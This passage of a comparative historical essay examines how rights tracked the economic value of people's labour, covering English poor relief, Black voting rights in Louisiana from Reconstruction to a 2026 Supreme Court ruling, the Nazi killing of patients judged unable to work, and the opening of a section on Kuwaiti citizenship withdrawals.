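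Boyer's research gives the commission's argument some support, but places the blame on farmers rather than labourers. If a parish will support unemployed workers all winter, farmers have less reason to keep employing them. Relief could therefore increase unemployment even if every labourer wanted to work.

### Why Parliament cut relief

The labour surplus alone does not explain the timing. If relief had depended directly on how scarce workers were, it should have fallen soon after 1815. Instead, real spending per person rose from 92 in 1813 to 117 in 1818 on the scale used above. Farmers still needed the same workers at harvest and could make other taxpayers help support them in winter. The surplus did make labourers easier to ignore once those in power wanted to save money, because employers could replace anyone who left.

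The cost to taxpayers is a better explanation, but it too had been high for decades. Relief spending peaked as a share of GDP around 1820 and had fallen by a quarter by 1831. The riots may have made relief seem less worth its cost, since generous payments had not prevented them.

Thomas Malthus had argued since 1798 that poor relief encouraged people to have more children than the country could feed. Payments for large families may have had some such effect, and Malthus helped turn opinion against the poor laws. His ideas explain why reformers thought cuts would help the poor, but they explain the timing less well, since they had been well known for more than thirty years before Parliament acted in 1834.

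Property owners' greater power after 1832 may have made the Act easier to pass, but both parties had wanted reform before then. The change in who controlled relief locally was probably more important. The old parish meetings had favoured farmers who occupied land and hired labour, whereas the new system also gave votes to landowners, who had less reason to subsidise their tenants' wage bills. Boyer thinks spending fell partly because the hiring farmers lost power. On this view, labourers had kept their relief partly because it was useful to the employers who ran it, and lost much of it when those employers lost control.

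### Relief and the vote

People who accepted poor relief also lost the right to vote. This made little difference to labourers in 1834, since hardly any could vote, but it mattered more as Parliament extended the vote to working-class householders in 1867 and 1884. A man could also lose his vote because of relief given to someone he had to support, such as a child. Men who needed relief therefore could not vote for better treatment.

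Higginbotham's *Poor Relief Disfranchisement* describes an exception from 1885 that let people vote if the only poor relief they received was medical care. The *Representation of the People Act* (1918) ended the disqualification of people on poor relief for both parliamentary and local elections, though the House of Lords had tried to keep it for local ones (Hansard, 1918). The same Act gave the vote to nearly all adult men and to many women over 30, near the end of a war that had required millions of soldiers.

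### New entitlements from 1908

Parliament began to replace the Poor Law before it restored the vote to people on relief. In 1908 it introduced weekly pensions for poor people over 70, who could receive them without entering a workhouse or losing the vote. In 1911 it added national insurance against sickness and, for some workers, unemployment. By then many working men could vote, unlike the labourers of 1834. Their votes may have helped bring back support that their value as workers had not protected.

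In the 1920s unemployment rose so high that many people used up their insurance or did not qualify for it. They turned to the Poor Law, and guardians relieved nearly all of them outside the workhouse. Between 1921 and 1923 outdoor relief grew by 1,051,000 people, while the number in workhouses grew by only 21,000. People on relief could now vote for the guardians who decided what they received, and some guardians objected. In 1927 the Bradford board, supported by Cardiff's, asked the government to once again take the vote away from people on relief (Hansard (1927)). The next year a member of Parliament proposed a narrower ban that covered only elections of guardians (Hansard (1928)).

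Parliament abolished the poor law unions in 1929 and moved relief to the counties and large towns. The National Assistance Act of 1948 repealed what remained of the Poor Law and set up a national board to support people whom insurance did not cover.

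## Black Southerners' voting rights, lost under cotton and regained as it was mechanised

England's farm labourers lost much of their claim to poor relief when villages had more workers than they could employ. But in the American South, Black men lost the vote while cotton planters still depended on their work, and Black Southerners regained it in the 1960s, as machines took over the harvest. If rights simply followed the value of people's labour, Black men should have kept the vote while planters needed them, and Black Southerners should not have regained it as that need declined.

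### From 130,000 registered voters to 730

Black men in the South first gained the vote through federal power. After the Civil War, Congress made Black suffrage a condition for readmitting the Confederate states, and from 1867 the army supervised voter registration there. The Fifteenth Amendment to the Constitution, ratified in 1870, forbids federal and state governments to deny anyone the vote because of race.

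In Louisiana, half the delegates who wrote the state constitution of 1868 were Black, and over the next three decades 32 Black men served as state senators and 95 as state representatives. These figures come from *United States v. State of Louisiana*, in which the federal judge John Minor Wisdom (1963) reviewed the state's history to explain why one of its registration tests was unconstitutional.

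White opponents responded with violence. At Colfax in 1873, 59 Black people and two white people died. The next year the White League, an armed organisation that openly advocated white supremacy, seized control of New Orleans until President Grant sent troops. In April 1877, as part of a deal over a disputed presidential election, President Hayes withdrew the troops and recognised the White League's candidate as governor.

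Black voters nevertheless stayed on the rolls for another twenty years. Wisdom suggests that the delegates who wrote the 1879 constitution may have left Black voting rights alone because they feared another federal intervention. All parties then competed for Black votes. But men on the rolls could not always vote freely. In 1896 Governor Murphy Foster ran on a white supremacist platform and won his largest majorities in the parishes (Louisiana's counties) with the most Black voters. Wisdom mentions vote-buying, and threats or false counts may also have contributed.

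That election alarmed the Democrats because Republicans, Populists and sugar growers had united against Foster. When white voters split like this, Black voters could decide the result. The state passed new registration laws, and by 1898 nine-tenths of Black voters and more than half of white voters had disappeared from the rolls, according to the Louisiana history site 64 Parishes. The state held a referendum on whether to call a constitutional convention only after these voters were gone. Levinson argued that people who have the vote will not vote to give it up, but most of those who stood to lose it could no longer vote in the referendum.

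The Louisiana convention met in February 1898. One of its leading members said its purpose was "to establish the supremacy of the white race". It adopted literacy and property tests, and a "grandfather clause" that exempted any man who could vote on or before 1 January 1867, along with his sons and grandsons. Hardly any Black man in the state could vote by that date, so the clause helped almost only white men, although it did not mention race. In *The Missing and Misplaced History in Shelby County, Alabama v. Holder*, Medina uses the convention as an example of lawmakers deliberately discriminating through rules that looked neutral.

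| Louisiana | Black voters registered | White voters registered |
|---|---|---|
| 1867 | 84,527 | 45,189 |
| 1888 | 127,923 | 126,884 |
| January 1897 | 130,344 | 164,088 |
| 1898, before the new constitution | 12,902 | 74,133 |
| March 1900 | 5,320 | 125,437 |

White registration recovered to about three-quarters of its 1897 level, while Black registration kept falling. It fell to 1,342 in 1904, according to the Center for History and New Media's *One Vote Less*, and to 730 in 1910, less than half a percent of the state's adult Black men. Mississippi had already rewritten its constitution in 1890, after which fewer than 9,000 of its 147,000 Black residents of voting age were registered. Other southern states used similar tests, along with poll taxes and whites-only Democratic primaries.

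The Fifteenth Amendment remained in the Constitution, but Black Southerners, like Korean daughters after the 17th century, could not enforce their written right. The Supreme Court ruled against grandfather clauses in 1915, but Louisiana later required applicants for voter registration to interpret a section of the state or federal constitution. One possible question was about the courts' power to issue "writs of mandamus, certiorari, prohibition, quo warranto". The registrar chose the section and judged the answer, and in many parishes registrars were hard to satisfy if the applicant was Black.

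### Cheap labour without votes

Planters needed Black workers throughout this period. As in the second serfdom, scarce labour gave landowners a reason to coerce workers as well as compete for them. The Economic Policy Institute describes how, right after the war, the Black Codes forced freed people to sign exploitative contracts, often on the plantations where they had been slaves. Vagrancy laws made unemployment a crime, and states leased convicts to private businesses. According to *James Lee Dickey*, a study of a Black leader in Texas, Georgia's Governor Smith boasted that his state could obey every federal law and still "retain our old plantation system".

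Debt also tied workers to the land. Many Black families were sharecroppers, who farmed a planter's land in return for part of the crop. They had no income in winter, so the planter lent them food, clothes and soap, a loan called the "furnish". At the "settle" after the harvest, the planter deducted the loan from their share, which often left them in debt (SNCC Digital Gateway's *Leflore County cuts off surplus commodities*). The planter kept the accounts, and sharecroppers had little chance of a fair hearing from officials they could not vote out.

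The economic historian Gavin Wright thinks southern politicians deliberately kept the region's labour market separate from the rest of the country's. As *Machinery Has Completely Taken Over* (Heinicke and Grove, 2008) summarises his view, the politicians withheld education from people who might otherwise have moved away, and resisted federal measures that could have raised wages. Black voters would have had good reason to oppose both policies.

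In Louisiana, the immediate motive for disfranchisement seems to have been party competition, so planters did not necessarily take away the vote to lower wages. The white politicians who disagreed about tariffs and a state lottery would have wanted to exclude Black voters even if nobody had grown cotton. But disfranchisement made coercion easier, and planters' need for labour did not protect the vote, because workers without land or savings could not easily withhold their labour and so had little leverage.

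### Why planters opposed federal welfare

The economists Lee Alston and Joseph Ferrie have argued that machines changed what southern landowners wanted from the federal government. *Paternalism in Agricultural Labor Contracts in the U.S. South* (Alston and Ferrie, 1993) describes an unwritten bargain in which workers offered loyal service and planters provided goods that workers could not easily buy, such as help in old age, credit, or protection from hostile officials.

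Planters benefited when workers depended on their goodwill. Cotton needed a lot of labour, spread over many small plots, and supervision was expensive. A dependent worker needed less watching and was less likely to leave before the harvest. Planters also gained from white society's hostility to Black people, because the more a Black family had to fear from the sheriff, the more it needed a white landowner who would speak for it.

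A federal pension or unemployment benefit would have made the planter's help less valuable to his workers. Alston and Ferrie (1985), in *Labor Costs, Paternalism, and Loyalty in Southern Agriculture*, argue that this is why southern legislators resisted the early welfare state in the 1930s. They could block it because the South had only one serious party and kept re-electing the same members, and Congress gave committee chairs to those who had served longest. Disfranchisement also helped, since those members did not have to answer to Black voters.

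Most of Alston and Ferrie's evidence concerns three federal programmes. The historian J. Morgan Kousser reviewed their later book on the subject for the Independent Institute and describes them as follows:

- Southern members of Congress opposed covering farm workers under the Social Security Act of 1935, which created old-age pensions and unemployment insurance.
- The Farm Security Administration lent money to poor tenants and pressed for better tenancy contracts. Southern planters and their representatives objected more and more as it grew, and in 1943 Congress cut the programmes that most threatened them.
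- From 1942 to 1964 the bracero programme brought in temporary farm workers, mainly from Mexico. It had more support from southern members than from those of any other region, although Arkansas and Texas were the only southern states to receive many of the workers. Alston and Ferrie suggest that southern planters wanted other regions to have their own supply of labour, so that they would not recruit the South's.

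Southern politicians welcomed some federal spending, such as farm loans, crop price supports and flood control, none of which gave workers an alternative to depending on the planter. Racism alone does not explain why farm workers were excluded from Social Security, because the exclusion affected more white workers than Black ones.

English farmers supported poor relief before 1834, but they largely controlled it through their parish meetings, whereas planters could not control a pension paid from Washington.

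Once machines picked the cotton, planters needed far fewer workers and no longer had to secure their loyalty. Federal welfare could now benefit planters, because it would support old and unemployed people whom they might otherwise have felt obliged to help. According to this account, southern members of Congress therefore stopped blocking welfare, which allowed President Johnson's Great Society programmes of the mid-1960s to pass.

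### Did the machines come in time?

International Harvester began selling a mechanical cotton picker in 1948. Heinicke and Grove calculated when machines first picked 10 percent of each state's crop and how many years passed before they picked 90 percent.

| | Machines pick 10 percent | Machines pick 90 percent |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1951 | about 1967 |
| Louisiana | 1951 | about 1967 |
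| Mississippi | 1953 | about 1968 |
| Georgia | 1960 | about 1969 |
| Alabama | 1961 | about 1970 |

The Great Society fits these dates reasonably well, but Congress had already extended Social Security to farm workers through laws passed in 1950, 1954 and 1956, when people still picked most southern cotton by hand. Kousser objects that Alston and Ferrie mention these laws without explaining them. If southern members of Congress were protecting the planters' bargain with their workers, it is unclear why they gave up such an important part of it so early.

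Kousser also doubts the bargain itself. Nobody knows how many planters gave their workers anything worth having, and if few did, planters may have opposed federal benefits just to keep wages low. Large growers in California also fought government interference in farm labour, though they hired migrants and offered them no such protection. By the 1960s, southern politicians had more urban and suburban voters and depended less on planters. Kousser would want to see letters or statements in which members of Congress gave their reasons.

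These objections do more to weaken the claim that machines were the main cause of the welfare state than the claim that planters had a motive to oppose it. Even if Alston and Ferrie are right, their theory is mainly about claims on resources. Planters who had stopped opposing federal pensions for their workers might still have opposed letting them help elect the sheriff. Most senators from the former Confederate states voted against the Voting Rights Act in 1965.

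### Who left first, the workers or the jobs?

This is a case of people gaining rights as their labour lost value only if workers left the cotton fields because growers stopped needing them, which would make the growth in their rights harder to explain. If factories drew them away instead, they had better outside options than before, and their gains would fit the leverage explanation.

Holley (2000) takes the first view, arguing in *The Second Great Emancipation* that workers in the Mississippi Delta region left for new opportunities and that machines then allowed planters to keep growing cotton without them. An earlier study by Willis Peterson and Yoav Kislev attributed 79 percent of the fall in hand picking to higher factory wages and 21 percent to machines.

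*Better Opportunities or Worse?* (Grove and Heinicke, 2003) estimates supply and demand separately for twelve states and finds that falling demand for pickers contributed more to the decline of hand picking than better jobs elsewhere did. If workers had become scarce because they had better jobs to go to, growers should have had to pay the remaining pickers more. Instead, real pay for picking fell by 31 percent between 1949 and 1964, nearly twice as much as the price of cotton. Among the causes of the fall in demand were machines and the government, which limited how much cotton farmers could plant and, in some years, paid them to plant less. In 1958 farmers withdrew 4.9 million acres in this way, equal to 29 percent of the cotton land planted in 1956.

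Both sides may be right about different decades. Wright describes other jobs pulling workers away in the 1940s and growers pushing them out in the 1950s. During the Second World War, real pay for cotton picking more than doubled as the army and the factories took workers from the fields (Heinicke and Grove (2005), in *Labor Markets, Regional Diversity, and Cotton Harvest Mechanization*). Growers tried to keep workers from leaving and to agree on maximum wages, and the shortage encouraged manufacturers to finish developing the mechanical cotton picker. Even in the 1950s, the machine alone probably explains no more than a quarter of Black migration.

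Planters reduced their workforce gradually. In the Delta states, machine picking was already cheaper in 1949, at 9.4 cents a pound against 11.8 cents by hand (in 1960 prices), but growers still needed people to thin and weed the crop until the late 1950s. Some planters also let families stay and did not replace those who left. Others did not wait for families to leave. Mae Bertha Carter, who lived through the change, recalled the arrival of the mechanical pickers as "the time we was told to leave the farm".

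The value of cotton workers' labour fell before the Voting Rights Act, but American employers as a whole still needed workers. People who left the plantations could look for work in northern cities, though discrimination kept many of them out of the better jobs.

### Food and the vote in Leflore County

In Leflore County, Mississippi, officials used people's new poverty against them. By 1962 growers in the area relied more on machines than on sharecroppers, and many sharecroppers had lost their plantation homes and moved to Greenwood, the county seat. Smith's *The Greenwood Food Blockade* describes how dependent they were on surplus food that the federal government supplied and the county handed out. Organisers reported that Black families could not survive from one cotton season to the next without it.

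The Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee (SNCC), a civil rights organisation, had started registering Black voters in Greenwood. In the autumn of 1962 the county stopped distributing the food. Facing South's *Never Turn Back* (1987) dates the decision to October, while Smith dates it to November. Smith describes a meeting at which a bank president proposed the cut and those present voted for it by 40 to 29. More than 20,000 people lost the food, in a county of fewer than 50,000.

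The county said it could no longer afford to store and distribute the food. A 1963 account in the Civil Rights Movement Archive gives another official reason, that the board saw no need for it. SNCC called the decision a reprisal for voter registration, which seems more likely, since the two official reasons conflict and so many people plainly needed the food.

Alston and Ferrie's theory does not easily explain the decision. It implies that officials sympathetic to planters should have been glad to let the federal government feed workers whom planters no longer needed. The county gave up food that cost it little, apparently because keeping Black people from voting mattered more to its officials. Mechanisation may have made the food easier to give up, since planters who needed many workers at the next harvest would have had a reason to keep them fed.

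The plan failed. SNCC appealed to supporters in the North, and in February 1963 the comedian Dick Gregory chartered a plane to bring 14,000 pounds of food from Chicago. Hundreds of people queued for it, and organisers invited them to walk to the courthouse and register to vote first. According to the SNCC Digital Gateway, the SNCC leader Bob Moses thought the cut-off had shown Black residents the link between politics and "food on their table". In March the county started distributing food again after federal officials warned that they would otherwise take over the programme.

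Mississippi's politicians then adopted food stamps, which families had to buy at the time. Many could not afford them, and counties that joined the programme had to stop giving out free food. Smith reports that some people had to borrow from white grocers or the government to buy stamps, so the change preserved some of their old dependence.

### How the vote came back

By the time their labour lost value, Black Southerners had found other kinds of leverage, such as boycotts. After the Second World War, Medgar and Charles Evers organised a boycott of a grocery store in Decatur, Mississippi, that served mainly Black customers but had no Black employees. The owner hired Black workers once he began to lose business. Smith notes that economic punishment did not always work for white businesses that depended on Black customers.

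Migration gave Black Southerners more influence over Congress, because those who moved to northern cities could vote there. Grove and Heinicke write that this migration turned racial equality from a southern issue into a national one. By driving families off the land, planters may have helped create voters whom southern politicians could not disfranchise.

The Cold War gave federal officials another motive. In 1952 the Justice Department told the Supreme Court, in the school segregation case *Brown v. Board of Education*, that racial discrimination was helping Communist propaganda. This may explain why presidents wanted to be seen to act, but not why Congress passed a strong voting law in 1965 in particular, which the civil rights movement explains better. In March 1965 Alabama police attacked people marching from Selma for the right to vote, and President Johnson sent Congress a bill within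 two weeks.

Mechanisation explains the timing of these gains poorly. Kousser notes that nearly 40 percent of Black adults in the South were registered before the Act, although southeastern growers had picked almost all their cotton by hand until 1960. Machines reached the Mississippi Delta years before Georgia or Alabama, so if they had softened white resistance, it should have faded early there. But Delta officials were withholding food from would-be voters in 1962. More plausibly, mechanisation removed one motive for keeping Black Southerners powerless, while the movement and the federal government overcame the others.

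The Voting Rights Act suspended literacy tests across much of the South, and Congress later banned them nationwide. The Act also let federal officials register voters. It required states and counties with a record of discrimination to get federal approval before changing their voting rules, so that officials could not replace one unlawful test with another. Black citizens in Louisiana had gone about 67 years without an enforced right to vote, and it took federal power to secure that right, as it had in 1867.

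### The Voting Rights Act since 2013

In *Shelby County v. Holder* (2013), the Supreme Court struck down the formula that determined which places needed federal approval to change their voting rules, because it relied on outdated information. Congress did not replace the formula. States could then change their rules first and defend them in court afterwards, usually under Section 2 of the Act, which bans racial discrimination in voting nationwide.

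Section 2 also protected Black voters against vote dilution, in which a state lets people vote but draws districts so that their preferred candidates rarely win. In 1980 the Court suggested that challengers must prove that officials meant to discriminate. Congress responded in 1982 by amending the section to cover rules that resulted in discrimination, whatever their purpose.

The U.S. Supreme Court largely reversed this in *Louisiana v. Callais* on 29 April 2026. A federal judge had found that Louisiana probably needed a second majority-Black district among its six seats in the House of Representatives. The state drew one, and other voters sued. The justices ruled six to three that the new map was itself unlawful racial discrimination. They did not strike down Section 2, but a state now violates it only if the evidence strongly suggests that the state intentionally gave minority voters less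 opportunity because of their race.

Challengers must draw an alternative map without using race, and it has to meet all the state's legitimate goals, including political ones. If a state wants five of its six seats to be safely Republican, a map with a second district in which Black voters could elect a Democrat would fail, because it would leave at most four safe Republican seats. Challengers must also show that race, and not just party, explains how people vote, which is difficult where most Black voters are Democrats and most white voters are Republicans.

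The majority argued that the Constitution almost never allows governments to treat people differently by race, and that the South had made great progress against discrimination. It also worried that people were using Section 2 to bring what were really complaints about partisan maps, which federal courts do not hear. The Washington Examiner's *Supreme Court strikes down race-based redistricting map in Louisiana* (2026) emphasised that states would be freer to draw districts without putting race first. Karlan (2026), in *Bang, Bang, Bang*, thinks the decision could dismantle a fundamental part of the 1960s civil rights reforms. Justice Elena Kagan warned in her dissent that the decision "threatens a half-century's worth of gains in voting equality" (Equal Justice Initiative's *Supreme Court Undermines Black Political Participation in Devastating Ruling* (2026)).

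Louisiana's governor postponed the House primaries due on 16 May so that the legislature could redraw the map. The state discarded 45,000 absentee ballots, according to a column from States Newsroom. By the end of May, the legislature had passed a map that removed a majority-Black district and was likely to give Republicans another seat (PBS News' *Louisiana passes new congressional map to eliminate majority-Black district* (2026)). In Mississippi, Black voters had won a case over state supreme court districts and expected special elections under a fairer map. Bedillion (2026) reports in *How the U.S. Supreme Court Erased a Key Voting Rights Win* that *Callais* undid that victory.

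The historian Gregory Downs has compared these changes to the end of Reconstruction, the period of federal protection after the Civil War (Russell, 2026, *How a Supreme Court Voting Rights Ruling Echoes the End of Reconstruction*). In both periods the written right survived while federal protection weakened, and state politicians stood to gain because race and party were closely linked. The loss in 2026 is much smaller, since Black citizens can still register and vote, and there is no sign that it was related to the value of their labour. But the loss may be hard to undo. Congress overrode the Court in 1982 by rewriting Section 2, but the Court now holds that the Fifteenth Amendment does not let Congress ban voting rules merely because they affect one race more than another.

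## The killing of patients judged unable to work in Nazi Germany

In Nazi Germany, officials considered how much work each psychiatric patient could do when deciding whom to kill, whereas Louisiana took the vote from Black men regardless of how useful their work was. The German officials gassed about 70,000 patients in 1940 and 1941, and hospital staff killed many more by other means until 1945. Patients lost not only their claim to care that others paid for, but also the more basic right not to be killed. This right belonged in law to everyone, unlike a medieval peasant's right to leave an estate.

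### The cost of care before 1939

In 1920 the lawyer Karl Binding and the psychiatrist Alfred Hoche published a book that argued for permitting the destruction of "life unworthy of life". They discussed both incurably ill people who asked to die and mentally ill and disabled people who had not asked. Hoche's criteria were whether a person had any self-awareness, did productive work, and needed others' care. He called those who failed these tests "ballast existences" and wrote that killing them would be permissible and useful. According to Consider the Source New York, Binding and Hoche also stressed how much public institutions cost, and their proposal divided doctors, lawyers and politicians.

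The argument intensified during the Great Depression, when institutions cut staff, food and heating. Most people who wrote about these cuts agreed that resources should go to the patients most likely to recover, so the chronically ill suffered most.

Weindling describes a 1929 speech in which Hitler presented spending on disabled and mentally ill people as a threat to the nation's racial health. After the Nazis took power, school textbooks included exercises on how many houses the state could have built for the price of an asylum. A propaganda poster with the words "that is your money too" put the lifetime cost of one patient at 60,000 Reichsmarks.

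A 1933 law allowed the state to sterilise people whose conditions it considered hereditary. Pearce, in *Remembering the ‘Unwanted’ Victims*, puts the number of forced sterilisations between 1934 and 1945 at 400,000. The government's main aim was eugenic, to improve the population by controlling who had children. Sterilisation did not have to lead to killing. Several other countries had compulsory sterilisation in the 1930s, and a history published by JewishGen notes that none of them seriously considered killing patients.

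### How officials selected patients

In the summer of 1939 officials from Hitler's private chancellery presented their plan to a group of influential psychiatrists, who all agreed to take part. In October Hitler signed a note authorising Philipp Bouhler, who ran the chancellery, and Karl Brandt, his doctor, to let selected physicians grant incurable patients a "mercy death". He backdated it to 1 September, the day the war began. The programme later became known as Aktion T4, after its office at Tiergartenstrasse 4 in Berlin.

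That October the Interior Ministry began sending registration forms to psychiatric hospitals, homes and other institutions, saying it needed the information for economic planning. Staff had to report patients with schizophrenia, epilepsy, "feeble-mindedness" and certain other conditions if they could do no work or only "mechanical" work, such as plucking horsehair or gluing bags. They also had to report anyone who had been in an institution for five years, patients who had committed crimes, and patients who were not German. The form asked for race and citizenship. It also required detailed descriptions of how productively the patient worked, according to GHDI, an online collection of German historical documents.

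Clerks then copied each form and sent it to three of the programme's 42 medical reviewers, according to Bremer's *Kinder und Jugendliche der Landesheil- und Pflegeanstalt Uchtspringe als Opfer* (2024). Each reviewer marked it with a red plus for death, a blue minus for life, or a question mark. Reviewers usually decided from the form alone.

At first, many hospital staff did not know what the forms were for. One doctor quoted in Lifton's *The Nazi Doctors* thought the government wanted to give better food to patients who could recover or work. Others feared that the government would take their best workers away, so they described these patients as less capable than they were, which often caused the patients' deaths. Staff elsewhere may have overstated patients' abilities. When the T4 office suspected an institution of reporting too many good workers, it sent its own doctors, who selected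 large numbers of patients for killing.

Buses took the selected patients to one of six killing centres, often after a stay at another institution, which made it harder for relatives to trace them. Staff there killed the patients with carbon monoxide and sent their families letters giving a false cause of death. Between January 1940 and August 1941 they killed 70,273 people in this way.

Pearce estimates that some 200,000 people were killed in Germany and Austria from 1939 to 1945, and at least 100,000 elsewhere in occupied Europe. Hohendorf (2016) also estimates 300,000, but for German territory. The totals are uncertain because many patients later died of hunger or drugs in ordinary hospitals. Historians have to estimate some of these killings by comparing the number of deaths with the number expected from pre-war death rates.

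### What the patients' files show

For decades historians depended mainly on trial records and what individual institutions had kept. In the early 1990s, researchers found some of the victims' medical files in the archive of East Germany's Ministry for State Security. *Renaming of Hallervorden–Spatz disease* puts the number at 30,146, less than half of all T4 victims, and says that the missing files were probably destroyed before the war ended.

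A group at Heidelberg University, including Maike Rotzoll and Gerrit Hohendorf, used these files to study how the programme chose its victims. Their pilot study covered 185 people. Half were diagnosed with schizophrenia and 28 percent with feeble-mindedness, and the median stay in institutions was about ten years. About a third needed a lot of care and did no work. Nearly half were quiet or did mechanical work, and 5 percent did work that the group classed as productive.

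These figures include only people who died, so they cannot show what put a patient at risk. The group therefore compared a random sample of 3,000 victims' files with the files of patients who had survived.

The ability to work was the most important criterion. JewishGen reports that patients whom staff considered incapable of productive work were up to eight times as likely to be killed as those who could do it. Bad reports of a patient's behaviour in the institution also increased the risk, as did a stay of more than four years. Whether the illness was hereditary made no significant difference. T4-Denkmal's *Exclusion of adults* adds that most victims were women, mainly because staff rated their capacity for work lower than men's.

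The difference is especially clear at Uchtspringe, an institution in central Germany that sent about 1,800 patients to their deaths. Holocaust Centre North's *The Ability to Work* quotes these results from the Heidelberg research:

| Uchtspringe patients | Killed | Survived |
|---|---|---|
| Did no work | 54 percent | 4 percent |
| Classified as unable to learn | 70 percent | 5 percent |

All the adults in the surviving group worked. The 4 percent of the group who did not work were two children, which implies that the group had only about 50 people. Working was not enough to save a patient, since 46 percent of the victims did some work.

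Half of the victims who did no work were children. Bremer compared minors from Uchtspringe who were killed with others who survived, and found that selection up to the age of 10 depended mainly on whether a child seemed capable of education. From 11 to 21, it depended mainly on how well the patient worked, almost regardless of behaviour. Most of these patients had the same main diagnosis, congenital feeble-mindedness, so diagnosis probably had little effect on who was killed. This may not have been true everywhere, as research on 394 victims from the Günzburg hospital in Bavaria found that diagnosis and age did affect selection.

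The records of patients' work contain the opinions of staff, who may have given a quiet, cooperative patient more credit than a disruptive one for the same work. Institutions could also make people unable to work by underfeeding them. The study is strong evidence that a poor work report put a patient in danger, but weaker evidence of how much work the patient could have done.

### Economic and racial motives

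In March 1941, Bouhler and Brandt agreed that the programme should kill everyone unable to do productive work even inside an institution, not only the "mentally dead". This agreement and the files contradict the view, held by several eminent historians before the Heidelberg study, that the killers mainly wanted to remove hereditary illness from the population. One of these historians wrote that heredity had determined the selection of the victims.

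Other documents also point to an economic motive. In 1945 American soldiers found statistics at the Hartheim killing centre on how much money the killings had supposedly saved. During the war, the government also wanted hospital beds, staff and supplies for wounded soldiers, civilian casualties and ethnic Germans resettled from abroad. The historian Götz Aly has argued that a group of experts planned the killings as a rational economic and population policy. Psychiatrists in the programme drew up plans to give modern treatment to patients who could return to work, and to exploit or kill the rest. But another historian, Dirk Blasius, thinks these plans had no practical importance and were mainly a response to the damage the killings had done to psychiatry's reputation.

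The file study cannot show why the regime decided to kill patients, because it compares people who were already in institutions. Many of them had conditions the regime regarded as hereditary. Eugenic beliefs could have made all of them potential victims, even if their judged ability to work then determined which of them were killed.

From the spring of 1940, officials also gathered Jewish patients in separate institutions and had most of them killed because of their descent alone, whether or not they could work. In parts of occupied Poland and the Soviet Union, SS and police units killed patients by shooting, in gas vans and with explosives. Bailer and Wetzel (2019), in *Mass Murder of People with Disabilities and the Holocaust*, attribute the murder of disabled people to both racist and economic reasons.

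The Nazis' economic and eugenic motives were hard to separate. In 1940 the Interior Ministry issued guidelines on hereditary health that required a person's productivity to be decisive in eugenic selection. A productive family could count as valuable even if a few of its members had hereditary defects. The regime therefore considered people's productivity as part of assessing their biological worth, as well as to save money.

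Germany was short of workers during the war and used millions of foreign forced labourers, so a surplus of labour cannot explain the killings. The shortage probably helped patients who worked well, because institutions used their labour to reduce costs. It did not protect patients whom officials considered unable to work, and it may have put them in more danger by making the nurses and supplies they needed more valuable elsewhere.

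Saving money gave the regime a motive for the killings but does not fully explain them. The programme killed many people who did some work, and reviewers had only a form, so they could hardly judge whether a patient's work covered the cost of care. Other countries also had to pay for large asylums during the Depression but did not kill their patients. Those in charge of the programme also had to believe that people who could not support themselves had no right to live.

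### Murder remained a crime

Hitler's note was not a law, and Rom points out that the killings were still criminal offences under sections 211 and 212 of the German penal code. Patients kept their written right to life throughout, but could not enforce it. They were confined in institutions whose doctors reported to the programme, and until the buses came, few patients could have known that they needed protection.

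Some of the organisers wanted a law authorising the killings. Benzenhöfer has studied the drafts. Hitler's chancellery sent one out for comment in August 1940, but none came into force. Bremer thinks the government deliberately avoided a law, probably because a secret order was quicker and would not provoke the churches. If so, the government did not expect the public to accept the killings, even after years of propaganda about what patients cost. The belief that patients had a right to live had weakened most among the doctors and officials who had power over them.

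### Protests and the halt of August 1941

The killings did not stay secret. The T4 office sent some families two notices of the same death or gave an impossible cause, and by the summer of 1940 relatives were comparing what they knew. On 19 July 1940 Theophil Wurm, the Protestant bishop of Württemberg, wrote to the interior minister in protest, warning that there was no stopping on this slippery slope. The book *Auf dieser schiefen Ebene gibt es kein Halten mehr* takes its title from his letter. In August 1941 Clemens August von Galen, the Catholic bishop of Münster, condemned the killings in a sermon and warned that the same reasoning threatened anyone who became too old or too badly injured to work.

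Hitler ordered an end to the gassing of patients on 24 August 1941. GHDI attributes the order to public protest, whereas The Conversation (2023) reports that the programme had reached its quota of 70,000 victims. The total was very close to that number, but the T4 office remained ready to resume, which suggests its leaders did not think they had finished. Viktor Brack, one of the organisers, testified after the war that he had received an order to stop, and that Bouhler had wanted to keep the staff together for a new programme once the war was over. Many of the staff went to occupied Poland, where they helped run the death camps at Belzec, Sobibor and Treblinka.

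Protest alone may not explain the timing either, since Wurm had written more than a year earlier. By August 1941 the invasion of the Soviet Union was slowing, British aircraft were bombing German cities, and public morale had fallen. The regime needed Germans to keep working and fighting, so their anger mattered more than it had in 1940. This gave patients' relatives and fellow churchgoers some leverage that the patients themselves lacked.

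That leverage stopped the most visible killings but did not save most of the remaining patients. Hospitals, supported by the T4 office, went on killing people with starvation diets and drug overdoses. These killings are harder to prove because the deaths could pass for natural ones. In *Überlebenswahrscheinlichkeits-Analyse und statistischer Tötungsnachweis*, Heesch looked for statistical proof of killing among 175 women whom officials moved out of the Rickling institutions in November 1941. Heesch compared how long the women survived according to their ability to work, the care they needed and their behaviour.

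The victims also came to include residents of old people's homes and workhouses, and teenagers in care whom officials considered impossible to educate. Doctors from the T4 programme selected concentration camp prisoners who were too ill to work, and between 15,000 and 20,000 of them died. Foreign workers could usually get expensive hospital treatment only if officials expected enough work from them in return. Those who developed tuberculosis or a mental illness could be killed.

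Patients regained an enforceable right to life only after the Allies defeated Germany in 1945, decades before today's disability rights laws. Some of the killers stood trial and cited Hitler's note in their defence, but German courts treated many of them leniently. West Germany's main compensation law did not cover people whom the Nazi state had sterilised. From the mid-1980s they could receive a single payment of 5,000 marks, but the government did not accept any legal duty to compensate them.

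## Kuwait: citizenship withdrawn in a state that lives on oil

Kuwait's rulers have needed little work from most citizens since oil exports began in 1946, yet for decades they gave citizens free schooling and health care, government jobs and, eventually, wider voting rights. Since March 2024 the government has withdrawn nationality from more than 70,000 people. Nationality is a political right, but most claims on resources in Kuwait also depend on it, so a single decree can put a person's job, pension and home at risk.

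### Who does the work

A rentier state gets most of its income from a resource such as oil rather than from taxing its people's work. Oil brings in about nine-tenths of the Kuwaiti government's revenue in an ordinary year, and nobody pays personal income tax. The government employs roughly four in five working citizens, subsidises fuel and electricity, and offers interest-free housing loans.

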